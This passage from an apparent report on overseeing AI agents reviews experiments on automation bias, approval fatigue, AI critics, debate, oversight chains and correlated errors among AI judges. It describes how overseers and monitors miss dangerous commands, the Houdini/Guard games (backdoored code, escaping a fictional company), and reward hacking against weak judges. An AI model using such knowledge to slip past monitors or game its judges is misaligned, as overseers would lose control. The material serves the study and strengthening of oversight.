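| £5,000 | 1 in 14,400 | about 43,000 |

The company can therefore grant the agent autonomy over £50 payments quite soon. But at 20 payments a day to new suppliers, it would need more than eight years to justify autonomy over £5,000 payments. The agent's thousands of stock corrections don't shorten that time, because they are little evidence of whether it can recognise a forged invoice.

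The managers also have to count the agent's failures before anyone corrects them. Azevedo uses the term "masking" for the mistake of counting only the failures that remain after correction. In one example, an agent is right 67% of the time and a reviewer corrects 70% of its errors, so 90% of the final outputs are right. Managers who relax the review because they see 90% will soon be getting 67%. If the agent tries to pay a forged invoice, its clean record ends, even if the clerk blocks the payment and the company loses nothing.

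The 3/*n* rule assumes that future actions will resemble past ones, and a model update can suddenly break that assumption. An AI supplier that replaces its model every few months would restart the eight-year count each time. Azevedo's model handles gradual change by letting old evidence lapse. If evidence accumulates five times as fast as it lapses, and missing evidence counts against the agent, an agent that is right 80% of the time scores only 67%. This scoring is cautious, but it doesn't help with a sudden change.

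Conditions can also change because the company relaxed its checks. *Quantifying Automation Risk* assumes that a system's failure rate doesn't depend on its level of automation, but acknowledges that this may be false if a more automated system handles more decisions and encounters new kinds of failure. Fraudsters make the problem worse, because once they learn that payments under £500 don't need a person's approval, they will send invoices for £490.

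An agent's actions are not always independent. If the agent misreads an instruction about discounts, it may get 600 emails wrong in a row, so 30,000 error-free actions from one quiet week are much weaker evidence than 30,000 spread over a year. A clean record also covers only the situations that arose, and according to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), thoroughly testing an agent's possible sequences of actions costs more than most organisations can afford.

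Showing that the risk is below even one in a million takes three years without an incident, so no realistic track record could justify giving the agent the power to cause a rare catastrophe. The managers would have to withhold that power or find another kind of evidence.

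## Experiments on people overseeing AI

The clerk's detection rate of 80% was a guess, and most of the calculations about monitoring depend on it. Experimenters can measure detection rates by making a machine fail on purpose and counting how many failures people catch. The measured rates are often far below 80%, though they vary widely with the task.

### Monitoring a reliable machine

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, asked 40 people to run a simple flight simulation for four half-hour sessions. Participants kept a target centred with a joystick and managed the fuel by hand. An automatic routine looked for system malfunctions, and participants had to notice any it missed. For some people the routine caught the same share of malfunctions throughout, and for others it alternated every ten minutes between catching many and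 catching few. After about 20 minutes, people with the constant routine were much worse at noticing missed malfunctions than people with the alternating one.

*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) gives more detail on a matching experiment with 24 adults. Sixteen malfunctions occurred every ten minutes, and the automated routine caught 14 of them at its high setting and 9 at its low one. After 40 minutes, people whose routine alternated between the settings caught more than 80% of the malfunctions it missed, while detection stayed low among people whose routine kept one setting. Whether that setting was high or low made no significant difference, so people seem to have stopped looking because the routine's reliability never changed, rather than because it was especially reliable.

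The researchers told participants that the routine was unreliable and needed supervision, but also told them to focus on the joystick and the fuel. Participants may therefore have neglected the routine partly because they were following instructions. The routine also failed every few minutes, far more often than a decent AI agent takes harmful actions.

In the 1993 experiments, people whose only task was monitoring caught failures very efficiently, whether or not the routine's reliability varied. Overseers of AI agents can rarely focus on monitoring alone. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* points out that the person who approves an agent's actions is usually also trying to get her own work done with it. A clerk who approves refunds while answering the phone, for example, is in a harder position than someone who only monitors.

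People who monitor alone for a long time tend to miss more as time passes, a decline psychologists call the vigilance decrement. In the 1940s the British psychologist Norman Mackworth had servicemen watch a pointer move round a blank clock face in small steps and report the occasional double step. They missed about 16% of the double steps in the first half-hour and about 26% in the second.

### Following a faulty aid

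Automation bias is the tendency to accept what an automated system proposes even when the available evidence shows it is wrong. It leads to omission errors, in which people miss a problem because the system didn't flag it, and commission errors, in which they follow the system's incorrect instructions. In *Automation*, a report for NASA, the psychologist Linda Skitka measured both in 80 students who flew eight short simulated flights.

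The students had to press the right button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or their aircraft passed a marker on a map. Half of them had an aid that announced these events. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on another six. Skitka told the students that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and other instruments were always accurate.

Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while students without it missed only 0.18. The aid also gave six wrong instructions. Students followed an average of 3.92 of them, and almost a quarter of the students followed all six. They could have avoided all of these errors by looking at the gauges.

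On average, the students underrated the aid, guessing it was right about 82% of the time when the true figure was 94% for each kind of failure. Telling overseers to trust a system less may therefore do little good. The students who made the most errors tended to be those who said the aid let them offload responsibility, though this is only a correlation.

The aid still helped on average. Students with it responded correctly to 88.7 of 100 events, compared with 83.7 without it. They gained about 11 correct responses on the 88 events that the aid handled properly and lost about 6 on the 12 where it failed. If each of those 12 events had mattered more than about 1.8 times as much as each of the other 88, the students would have been better off without the aid. In aviation or at the parts company, the cases a machine gets wrong could easily be that much more serious.

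### Whether a person and an AI do better together

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. Combinations tended to fall short on decision-making tasks and did better on tasks that involved creating something. They also tended to outperform people alone when people were better than the AI, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

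Adding a competent overseer can make a system less accurate. Suppose an AI is right 90% of the time, and its overseer corrects 40% of its errors but wrongly overrules 10% of its correct answers. Together they are right 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 85% of the time. To do at least as well as the AI alone, the overseer could overrule no more than about 4% of its correct answers.

A later meta-analysis, *AutoAnalysis* (2026), found similar results. It updates itself as new studies appear and now covers 1,955 results from 420 papers. Combinations of people and AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, so the average combination would do better than roughly 70% of people working alone. But in the experiments that also tested AI alone, combinations did worse than whichever of people or AI performed better alone, by 0.35 standard deviations.

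These averages are a good reason not to assume that adding a person improves accuracy. They are weaker evidence against human oversight, because they don't show whether the errors people prevent are worse than the ones they introduce.

### Correcting discriminatory recommendations

Laws and policies often rely on people to stop an AI system from discriminating. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether people do this in an experiment with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Participants made hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from either an AI programmed to be fair or a generic one that discriminated.

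Gaudeul and colleagues report that participants followed the AI's advice in 55% of cases, whether it came from the generic AI or the fair one. Human oversight didn't prevent the generic AI's discrimination. According to the EU Policy Lab (2025), which is part of the same research centre as Gaudeul and colleagues, the fair AI reduced gender bias in the final decisions but didn't eliminate it, because participants had biases of their own.

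If the choice is between two applicants, someone who ignored the advice completely would still agree with it about half the time, so a rate of 55% isn't blind obedience. This may be why an earlier account by the EU Policy Lab (2024) said the overseers had "largely ignored AI advice". Either way, they didn't selectively reject the discriminatory recommendations, which isn't surprising, since discrimination rarely shows in a single decision. In interviews, participants also put their company's interests ahead of fairness, which Sterz and colleagues would count as a lack of fitting intentions.

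*Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*, an article in the trade magazine HRD, describes a similar experiment at the University of Washington. Participants picked three of five candidates to interview. Four of the five were equally qualified, and the candidates' names and memberships signalled their race. Participants did this once without AI and then with neutral, moderately biased or severely biased recommendations, which the researchers wrote to control the amount of bias. Participants' choices mirrored the bias in the recommendations. An implicit association test, which measures how quickly people link social groups with good or bad qualities, is a simple precaution, but taking one first reduced the bias by only 13%.

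Both experiments used invented applicants, so no real person was denied a job or a loan. Unlike most laboratory studies of oversight, though, they tested decisions that people make in real jobs.

### Approving an agent's commands

Coding agents ask for permission before they run certain commands on a programmer's computer. Most of the commands are harmless, so the programmer may develop approval fatigue and stop reading them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the largest experiment on this, with 1,053 paid testers who used Claude Code, the company's coding agent.

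An outside research company recruited the testers and gave them coding work in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not why. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission request, and the company recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no damage, because only the text had changed. Anthropic tested its automated classifier on the same commands. The classifier blocks actions it classifies as irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment.

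The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%, and the classifier blocked 937, or 89%. Anthropic's figures for where they disagreed make it possible to fill in the rest:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

A company that used both the testers and the classifier would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than with the classifier alone. A second check was needed for the commands that the classifier missed, but the testers caught only about 5% of those, compared with 15% of the commands it blocked.

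Testers also blocked a smaller share of dangerous commands as a session went on. The share fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Approval fatigue is the obvious explanation, but Anthropic doesn't say how it chose when to introduce the dangerous command, and testers who got through 50 requests may have been hastier to begin with.

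There are good reasons to be careful with these results. Anthropic sells Claude Code, and it published the study to justify replacing most permission requests with the classifier. The testers worked on somebody else's code in a test environment, where deleting a database would not have harmed them. But people who know they are being evaluated might be more careful than usual, so it is hard to say which way the setting biased the result.

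A more basic problem is that Anthropic gives no false alarm rate for either the people or the classifier. Without one, the comparison can't show how much better the classifier is at telling dangerous commands from harmless ones, although the difference between 13.6% and 89% is probably too large to come entirely from the classifier blocking more readily.

Simon Willison (2026), a software developer, accepted in a blog post that the classifier was better than constantly asking people to approve actions. But he noted that it still let 11% of the dangerous commands through, and he asked for independent confirmation of Anthropic's broader claims about resisting attacks. He preferred to run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm. This is control in the sense used here, and it doesn't depend on anyone's attention.

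Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. That may be consistent with its results, since someone who sees two important requests a day might read them properly. Anthropic reports that, in ordinary use, people reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval but only 3% of individual permission requests.

At a detection rate of 13.6%, much of the parts company's earlier plan would no longer be worthwhile. Reading every payment to a new supplier and every email that mentions prices would prevent about £36 of loss a day, instead of £213, and the 260 readings would cost £65 at 25p each. Only the payments would still be worth reading, because each reading would prevent about £1.20 of loss. Checking invoices is different from checking code, and the clerk may well do better than the testers did, but the managers can't assume so.

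### Checking finished work

An overseer who reviews a finished product has more time than one who approves individual steps, and can also test the product. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, studied how well 36 people with at least basic Python skills reviewed finished code. Each participant used a coding agent for six short programming tasks. In two tasks, the agent's code was correct. In two, it had a visible failure, meaning that it failed the checks supplied with the task and a comment explained why. In the other two, it had a silent defect, which broke one of the requirements but still passed the checks. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions.

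Participants readily identified the visible failures, though the design made these hard to miss, since nobody was supposed to hand in code until it passed the checks. They fixed only 28 of the 71 silent defects (39%). In 34 of the 43 tasks where they failed to fix the defect, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5.

Carelessness explains few of these failures. In 65 of the 71 tasks, participants did something beyond running the supplied checks. Dissanayake and colleagues traced where each attempt ended:

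| How far the participant got | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Relied on the supplied checks alone | 6 |
| Made only general checks, such as rerunning the example | 23 |
| Tested for a plausible problem, but the wrong one | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but didn't recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but didn't fix it | 4 |
| Fixed the defect | 28 |

In one task, the agent had to add up a customer's charges, and its code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Running the supplied example again would never reveal the defect. A participant could expose it by entering a charge and an equal refund, which should give a balance of zero, but to think of that test she first had to suspect that refunds might be a problem.

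In terms of the earlier formula, people detected about 45% of the silent defects and repaired 88% of those they detected. The 80% assumed for the clerk's detection therefore looks optimistic, while the 90% for her remediation looks about right. But success ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another, so the average depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose and can be misleading.

Programming skill seemed to help. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference, so someone who delegates work to agents every day may be no better at checking it than someone who rarely does. A company would probably do better to choose an overseer who knows the work.

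Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they fixed a silent defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they didn't. Some of the extra time must have gone on the repair itself, so these figures don't prove that another five minutes of checking would have caught the rest. Heart rate and breathing didn't distinguish successes from failures, and eye movements didn't do so reliably. People who succeeded spent more of their time not typing, perhaps because they were reading or thinking, so a manager who judged reviewers by how busy they seemed could reward the wrong ones.

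The tasks were short exercises with planted defects, and one participant said they saw little reason to put in much effort because the tasks felt low-stakes. Real programs are larger and harder to check, but the people who maintain them know them better and have to live with the mistakes.

### Attempts to raise detection

An AI's explanations are meant to help overseers judge its answers, but they can be persuasive without containing anything the overseer can check. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu et al., 2021) tested explanations with people who judged product reviews or answered law-school admission questions, using an AI about as accurate as they were. The explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong.

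Explanations work better when they make checking easier. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) had 731 people solve mazes with help from an AI. Explanations made people less likely to accept wrong answers when the maze was hard and the explanation made the answer easy to verify. Seeing the new bank account beside the one on file would probably help the clerk more than reading a paragraph about why the payment is legitimate.

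Another approach is to make people decide before they see the AI's answer. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) compared ordinary explanations with this and two other ways of interrupting quick acceptance of the AI's answer. Their 199 participants chose which ingredient to replace in a meal to reduce its carbohydrates. The interruptions reduced reliance on wrong advice, but participants disliked the designs that worked best. Deciding first also takes at least as long as doing the task without help, which removes much of the reason for having an AI.

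It works better for recommendations than for an agent's actions, because a request to pay an invoice already reveals the agent's conclusion. The company could still use a partial version, in which the clerk looks up the supplier's account in the records and types in its last four digits before the screen shows the account number on the invoice. That might take twenty seconds, which would be worthwhile for 20 payments a day but not for 3,000 stock corrections.

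Skitka tested several remedies at once in a second experiment with 144 students, 48 working alone and 96 in pairs. Some were told only that they could check the aid's instructions against the gauges, and others were told that they had to. A third group also learned about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. For half the students, the word "Verify" appeared with every instruction.

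| Training | Wrong instructions followed, out of 6 |
|---|---|
| Students may verify | 3.84 |
| Students must verify | 3.31 |
| Students must verify and learn about both kinds of error | 2.59 |

Training that taught participants about the errors reduced commission errors by about a third compared with the usual training. Without this training, neither an order to verify nor the on-screen prompt had a significant effect. None of the remedies reduced omission errors. This makes sense, since a rule about checking the aid's instructions doesn't help when the aid gives none.

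A second person made no significant difference to either kind of error. Skitka had expected that a partner might make people more vigilant, but also that sharing responsibility might lead them to put in less effort. The partners also had multiplication problems to solve, and both people watched the same screen. The result suggests that two people watching one display shouldn't be counted as two checks, though the experiment didn't test people who work separately, such as two clerks who each check an invoice.

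A 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, concluded that training and instructions can't prevent automation bias and that it affects teams as well as individuals. Skitka's result is consistent with this if "prevent" means "eliminate", because even her best-trained group followed more than two wrong instructions out of six. The training presumably took only a few minutes, so a modest improvement may still be worthwhile.

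The evidence for planting errors is better, though most of it comes from visual search. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people to look for tools in cluttered images. People missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1 in 100 did. Wolfe and colleagues (2007) found that short bursts of frequent targets, with feedback, helped people keep catching targets when these were rare again. The bursts worked mainly by making people more willing to report a target, so they also increased false alarms.

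The coding experiment offers some support too. After three tasks, Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants how their solutions had performed. Participants fixed 28% of silent defects before this feedback and 51% after it. Their checks were better targeted and they interpreted the results more accurately, though they didn't check more often. One participant said that an unexpected failure had made them suspect a trap. Because everyone received the feedback, practice could explain part of the improvement.

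Any such effect may be brief. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues treat it as suggestive. If it holds up, an overseer needs frequent reminders that the system can fail, and one fake invoice a month would do little.

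Planting fakes more often, at one a day among the 20 payments to new suppliers, would raise the share of bad payments in the clerk's queue from 0.2% to about 5% and take only thirty seconds of her time each day. Somebody would also have to write convincing fakes, tell her promptly when she missed one and make sure that no money left the account.

Shorter shifts are the oldest remedy. When Mackworth's servicemen alternated half an hour of watching with half an hour of rest, their detection no longer declined. That requires two people for every post, unless the resting person can do other useful work. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* also recommends rotating overseers and training them to recognise fatigue, but it didn't test either measure. For an agent's requests, limiting consecutive approvals may make more sense than limiting minutes. Anthropic's figures show that testers did worse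 after 50 requests, but not whether a break would have helped.

### Trained professionals and real stakes

Professionals also show automation bias. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. Very experienced radiologists chose the right category 82% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 46% when it was wrong. The least experienced fell from 80% to 20%. Skitka also reports that automation bias persisted when professional pilots flew a simulator in pairs.

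A radiologist in an experiment works under different conditions than she would in a hospital. She can't ask for the patient's earlier scans or call a colleague, and no patient will be harmed if she is wrong. In a hospital she might look longer because a life is at stake, or less carefully because her manager wants forty more scans read by five. Experiments can add time pressure or pay people for correct answers, but they can't easily reproduce the prospect of explaining a missed cancer to a family, or the awkwardness of stopping a system their employer has just spent millions on.

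Failures are also hard to study because they are rare. If the parts company wanted to see how its clerk handled 50 harmful payments at their natural rate of 1 in 500, she would have to read 25,000 payments, which would take five years. Experimenters instead put several failures into an hour or, as Anthropic did, show one failure to each of a thousand people. The first method probably makes people more alert than they would be at work. The second avoids this, but a single session can't reproduce the effect of months without a failure.

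Airports get around some of these problems by testing screeners during ordinary shifts, with their usual workload and distractions. Their X-ray machines can add the image of a fictional weapon to the scan of a real bag and record whether the screener reports it. The screener can't tell a fictional weapon from a real one until she has made her decision, so she has to treat both as real.

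## Experiments on overseers helped by AI

Training and shorter shifts may help the clerk at the parts company read more carefully, but she still won't be able to read 4,000 actions in an afternoon. They also do little for reviewers who don't know enough to suspect the right problem, like the participants in the coding experiment who never thought to test a refund. Research on scalable oversight tries to overcome both limits by having AI do part of the checking. But that AI can also be wrong, and its wrong answers can be persuasive.

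### Three arrangements

The simplest arrangement is an AI critic. The agent finishes a piece of work, such as a reply to a supplier who disputes a bill. A second AI reads the reply alongside the supplier's earlier messages and lists what looks wrong. The clerk then checks each point on the list and decides whether to send the reply. She no longer has to search for flaws, but she still has to tell real ones from invented ones, and the list leaves out any flaws the critic missed.

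In debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two equally capable AI systems defend opposite answers to a question. One might argue that an invoice is genuine and the other that it is forged. They take turns and can attack each other's arguments. A judge, who can be a person or a weaker AI, reads the exchange and picks a side. If one side points out that the supplier's tax number has changed, a judge who couldn't work out the answer alone only has to look up that number. Supporters of debate hope that lying convincingly is harder than exposing a lie, so that true answers tend to win.

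A chain of overseers is meant for systems too capable for any person to check. People first check a fairly weak AI system. Once they trust it, it oversees a somewhat stronger system, which then oversees an even stronger one. People directly check only the first system, so a mistake at any link can undermine everything after it.

### Critics and assistants

In 2024 McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI reported that CriticGPT, a model they had trained to criticise AI-written code, caught more bugs than unaided people. When the code contained natural mistakes, evaluators preferred its critiques to human ones in 63% of cases, according to *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026). But CriticGPT also invented bugs. People working with it invented fewer than it did alone, though Jain, Bridgers and colleagues point out in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) that the team still didn't outperform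 CriticGPT alone.

AI critics sometimes check material that people don't. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) had 45 expert scientists assess AI reviews of papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. One expert remarked that a human reviewer wouldn't have opened the raw code in which the AI had found an apparently serious error. Another thought an AI's objection was probably right but hadn't read all the code and couldn't be certain, and one checked an objection by asking a second AI. An AI critic can therefore give the overseer a claim that is nearly as hard to check as the original work.

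Poor suggestions also take up people's time. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) examined 278,790 code-review conversations from 300 open-source projects. Developers adopted only 16.6% of the AI reviewers' code suggestions, a significantly lower share than for human reviewers' suggestions. Some of the rejected suggestions may have been good, but someone still had to read them.

Jain and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, had better results when they gave people only the cases where the AI had low confidence. Human raters judged whether 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models were accurate. An AI fact-checker searched the web and rated each sentence 50 times, and its confidence was the share of those ratings that agreed. Overall, the fact-checker was right more often than the raters. But on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower, it was right 60.5% of the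 time, compared with 71.3% for the raters.

| Who rated the sentences | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Individual people | 75.1% |
| Several people, by majority vote | 80.6% |
| AI alone | 87.7% |
| AI, with people rating the 280 uncertain sentences | 89.3% |
| The same, with people also seeing evidence the AI had found | 91.3% |

The effect depended on the type of help. Raters relied too much on the AI when they saw its verdict and confidence, but they did better than without help when they saw only search results and quotations. As they gained practice, the evidence stopped helping, and showing them the AI's conclusions made them less accurate. A company that sets up this kind of help would have to keep testing whether it still works.

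The uncertain sentences were about 15% of the total in the experiment. If the same share of the agent's actions went to the clerk, she would get 584 a day, still more than the 480 she can read.

People can be less accurate when they question an AI than if they accepted all its answers. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) gave 192 people four two-choice questions each, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Participants answered, questioned a language model for as long as they liked, and answered again. They knew the model was right most of the time. When the researchers had asked it beforehand, it had answered three of each person's four questions correctly. Questioning the model raised participants' accuracy from 55% to 71%, but copying its original answers would have scored 75%.

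Participants gave the right answer to 72 of the 192 questions that the model had got wrong (38%). Their overall score implies that they also gave the wrong answer to about 18% of the questions that it had got right. Not all of the 72 were successes for oversight, because in 20 cases the model had switched to the right answer during the conversation. In 40, participants drew out contradictions, pieced the answer together from what they learned, or both.

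Half the participants read the model's arguments for both answers before they questioned it. This didn't significantly improve their overall accuracy, but it did help on the questions the model got wrong. In a second study, people researched a model's answers online and became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong.

### Debate before a judge

Reading arguments for both sides is a very short form of debate. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) describes the results of earlier tests of debate as mixed. In 2024 Khan and colleagues found that debates between AI models helped weaker judges when the debaters could read a text that the judges couldn't see. Another 2024 study found that when the debaters didn't have that advantage, debate didn't consistently beat letting the judge answer directly.

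Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI argues for an assigned answer that is wrong about half the time. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) tested both on 68 judges who already had opinions about COVID-19, half of them mainstream and half sceptical. The judges rated claims about the disease as true or false in 448 debates and 448 consultancies. Their accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and fell slightly with consultancy, from 61.4% to 60.0%.

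The danger of a single adviser was clearest in 140 consultancies where the judge began with the right answer and the AI argued for the wrong one. Only 49% of the final judgements in these consultancies were right. Judges with mainstream views were right much more often after debate than after consultancy (71% against 56%). The difference among sceptics was smaller (69% against 64%) and could be due to chance.

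Carro and colleagues ran a larger series of experiments with 507 human judges and debaters based on Claude Opus 4.5. The questions were about unfamiliar science and technology, and the researchers arranged for about half the judges to begin with a false belief about the topic. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy had no significant effect. Debate therefore corrected some false beliefs, but it didn't make individual judges reliable, since guessing would score 50%.

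Accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3% when small groups of judges read a debate and then voted, with votes weighted by confidence. Discussing the debate did not improve accuracy further. Judgements made with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100 were right 75% of the time, but they made up only 28% of the total, so the rest would still have to be settled another way.

AI judges benefited less consistently. Debate raised the accuracy of GPT-5.2 from 85% to 90% but lowered that of Gemma, a small open model, from 72% to 48%. A company that replaces its human judge with a cheap AI model therefore can't assume that debate will help the new judge. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) proposes that the two AI systems cooperate to reduce their disagreement to simpler points that a weak judge can verify. This resembles the clerk looking up a tax number, but it works only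 if the disagreement can be reduced to something she can look up.

Debate can also help during training. Developers often train a model on scores from an AI judge, and the model may learn to exploit the judge's mistakes instead of improving. This is called reward hacking. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model on maths problems with a weaker model as judge. Without a critic, the judge's scores kept rising while the share of correct answers fell. When a critic argued against each solution before the judge scored it, the judge remained reliable for much longer, and accuracy peaked at 74.7% instead of 72.6%. Training on the real answers instead of the judge's scores reached 77.3%.

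In early trials, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every exchange because the judge favoured length. Kenton and colleagues solved this by limiting critiques to 150 words, though the limit also kept out some useful detail. No people judged the solutions, so the experiment doesn't show whether a person would be less swayed by long critiques.

### Oversight as a game between unequal players

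Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure how oversight weakens as the overseen system becomes more capable than its overseer. They model oversight as a game between a Guard and a Houdini, which tries to get past the Guard. Each player has an Elo rating, the kind used in chess. If the Guard's rating is *G* and the Houdini's is *H*, then

P(Guard wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((*H* − *G*)/400)).

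Equal ratings give the Guard a 50% chance. If the Houdini is 400 points ahead, the chance is 1/11, or about 9%.

Those ratings measure skill at one game. To relate them to general ability, Engels and colleagues used ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare AI models' answers. They assumed that a model needs some minimum general ability to play a game at all, that its play improves steadily as its general ability rises above that minimum, and that its play stops improving once it has mastered the game. Language models played four games against each other. The researchers estimated how often oversight would succeed against a system 400 points stronger in general ability if the chain had the best number of links.

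| Game | The overseer's task | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers identify the secret killer among them | 13.5% |
| Debate | A judge picks the true side | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | A reviewer spots hidden malicious behaviour in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | A monitor stops an AI from escaping a fictional company | 9.4% |

Success falls further as the gap grows, except in debate, where it levels off near 50% because a judge who picks a side at random is right half the time. The 51.7% is therefore barely above chance. Debate was still promising in one respect, because more capable judges did better while more capable debaters were no better at fooling them. In Backdoor Code, general ability helped the attacker more than the reviewer, mainly because stronger models more often wrote backdoors that worked, rather than because their working backdoors were harder to spot.

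A chain replaces one large gap with several small ones, but every link has to succeed. Suppose that the overseer would be 600 points ahead against an equally capable opponent, and that the system to oversee is 800 points stronger than the first overseer. If each point of general ability adds one point of skill at the game, the formula gives these chances:

| Links in the chain | Chance that one link succeeds | Chance that all succeed |
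|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24% | 24% |
| 2 | 76% | 58% |
| 4 | 91% | 68% |
| 10 | 95% | 61% |
| 20 | 96% | 46% |

A chain of four links works much better than a single check, but a chain of twenty works worse than a chain of two. If the overseer has no advantage against an equal opponent, using a chain only lowers the chance of success. In that case, with a gap of 400 points, a single check would succeed 9% of the time and a chain of two 6%.

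Taken literally, the results for the four games mean that oversight fails between 48% and 91% of the time, which would be far too often for anything dangerous. If each new generation of AI needed another round of oversight and one failure were permanent, even a 99% success rate per round would leave less than a 50% chance of getting through 69 rounds without a failure. Engels and colleagues hope that better estimates of this kind will eventually let people compare AI oversight with numerical risk limits like those for aircraft and reactors.

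The games are still too artificial for that. The researchers prompted models to play a villain rather than training one to deceive or finding one that does. Engels and colleagues concede that many of the backdoors would have been obvious to a person. In Wargames, another language model decided whether the escape had worked, and in 12% of the games it introduced the same fictional scientist, Dr Anya Sharma, for the AI to manipulate. Chatbot Arena ratings partly reflect which answers people like. The chain calculation also treats the links as independent, although one corrupted overseer could affect all the later ones.

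Unlike the Guards, real supervisors can withdraw permissions, run the code in a sandbox or take a week to investigate. But a real system could have many more chances to find a weakness. These differences have opposite effects, so it is hard to say whether the estimates are too high or too low. The estimates also assume an opponent trying to get past the overseer, so the parts company shouldn't use them as detection rates for ordinary mistakes such as a wrong stock figure.

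### When the checker makes the same mistakes

An AI checker is most useful when it makes different mistakes from the system it checks. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models' answers to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company made more similar mistakes, but accurate models tended to share mistakes even when different companies had built them. Buying the checker from another supplier may therefore help less than managers expect.

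*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* compared 130 models and found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. Its measure of similarity leaves out the agreement that accuracy alone would produce. For example, two models that each get 90% of yes-or-no questions right would, by chance, both be right on 81% and both wrong on 1%, so they would agree on 82%. If they actually agree on 91%, that is halfway from 82% to complete agreement, so their similarity is 0.5.

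The same paper found that AI judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes were similar to their own, even after allowing for accuracy. For example, a large Qwen model judged 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers to be right and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions, at 51% against 41%. These results are correlations from test questions, so they don't show how often an agent and its checker would miss the same forged invoice.

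Adding more AI judges soon stops helping. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten AI judges, and concluded that the ten provided about as much information as 3.5 independent ones. A standard formula gives the same figure: for *n* judges with an average correlation *r*, the equivalent number of independent judges is

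*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) = 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21) ≈ 3.5.

At the same correlation, a hundred judges would be worth only 4.6 independent judges, and no number of them would be worth more than 4.8. High confidence doesn't necessarily mean that judges have avoided a shared mistake either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared specialised decision models with general language models and found that the language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors, even when set to work harder.

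For the parts company, a checker with different weaknesses from the agent's could be more useful than a slightly more accurate one that shares them. People can sometimes fill this role, as they did on the uncertain sentences in the fact-checking experiment, but the testers in Anthropic's study caught few of the dangerous commands that its classifier missed. Mixing AI models may also help. In experiments by Carro and colleagues, discussion raised the accuracy of panels of seven varied AI judges from 58% to 64%, but it didn't help panels of copies of one model.

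### What still needs a person

Most of these experiments used questions with known answers, because otherwise the researchers couldn't have scored the judges. Much of what the parts company wants from its agent can't be checked against known answers. If the agent gives a struggling customer an extra month to pay, a critic can point out that this breaks the company's 30-day rule, but the managers have to decide whether they want the rule enforced in such cases. They also have to decide how many harmless emails to delay to stop one leak.

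Agreement among AI judges can't settle questions of value. Seven models might all find it fair to refuse refunds to customers who complain often, but this doesn't give them the right to decide, and the customers may reasonably disagree. Even on factual questions, AI judges tend to follow the majority. Carro and colleagues found that in panels of three copies of one model, a judge that alone held the right answer gave it up 26% of the time, while a judge that alone held the wrong answer corrected it only 18% of the time.

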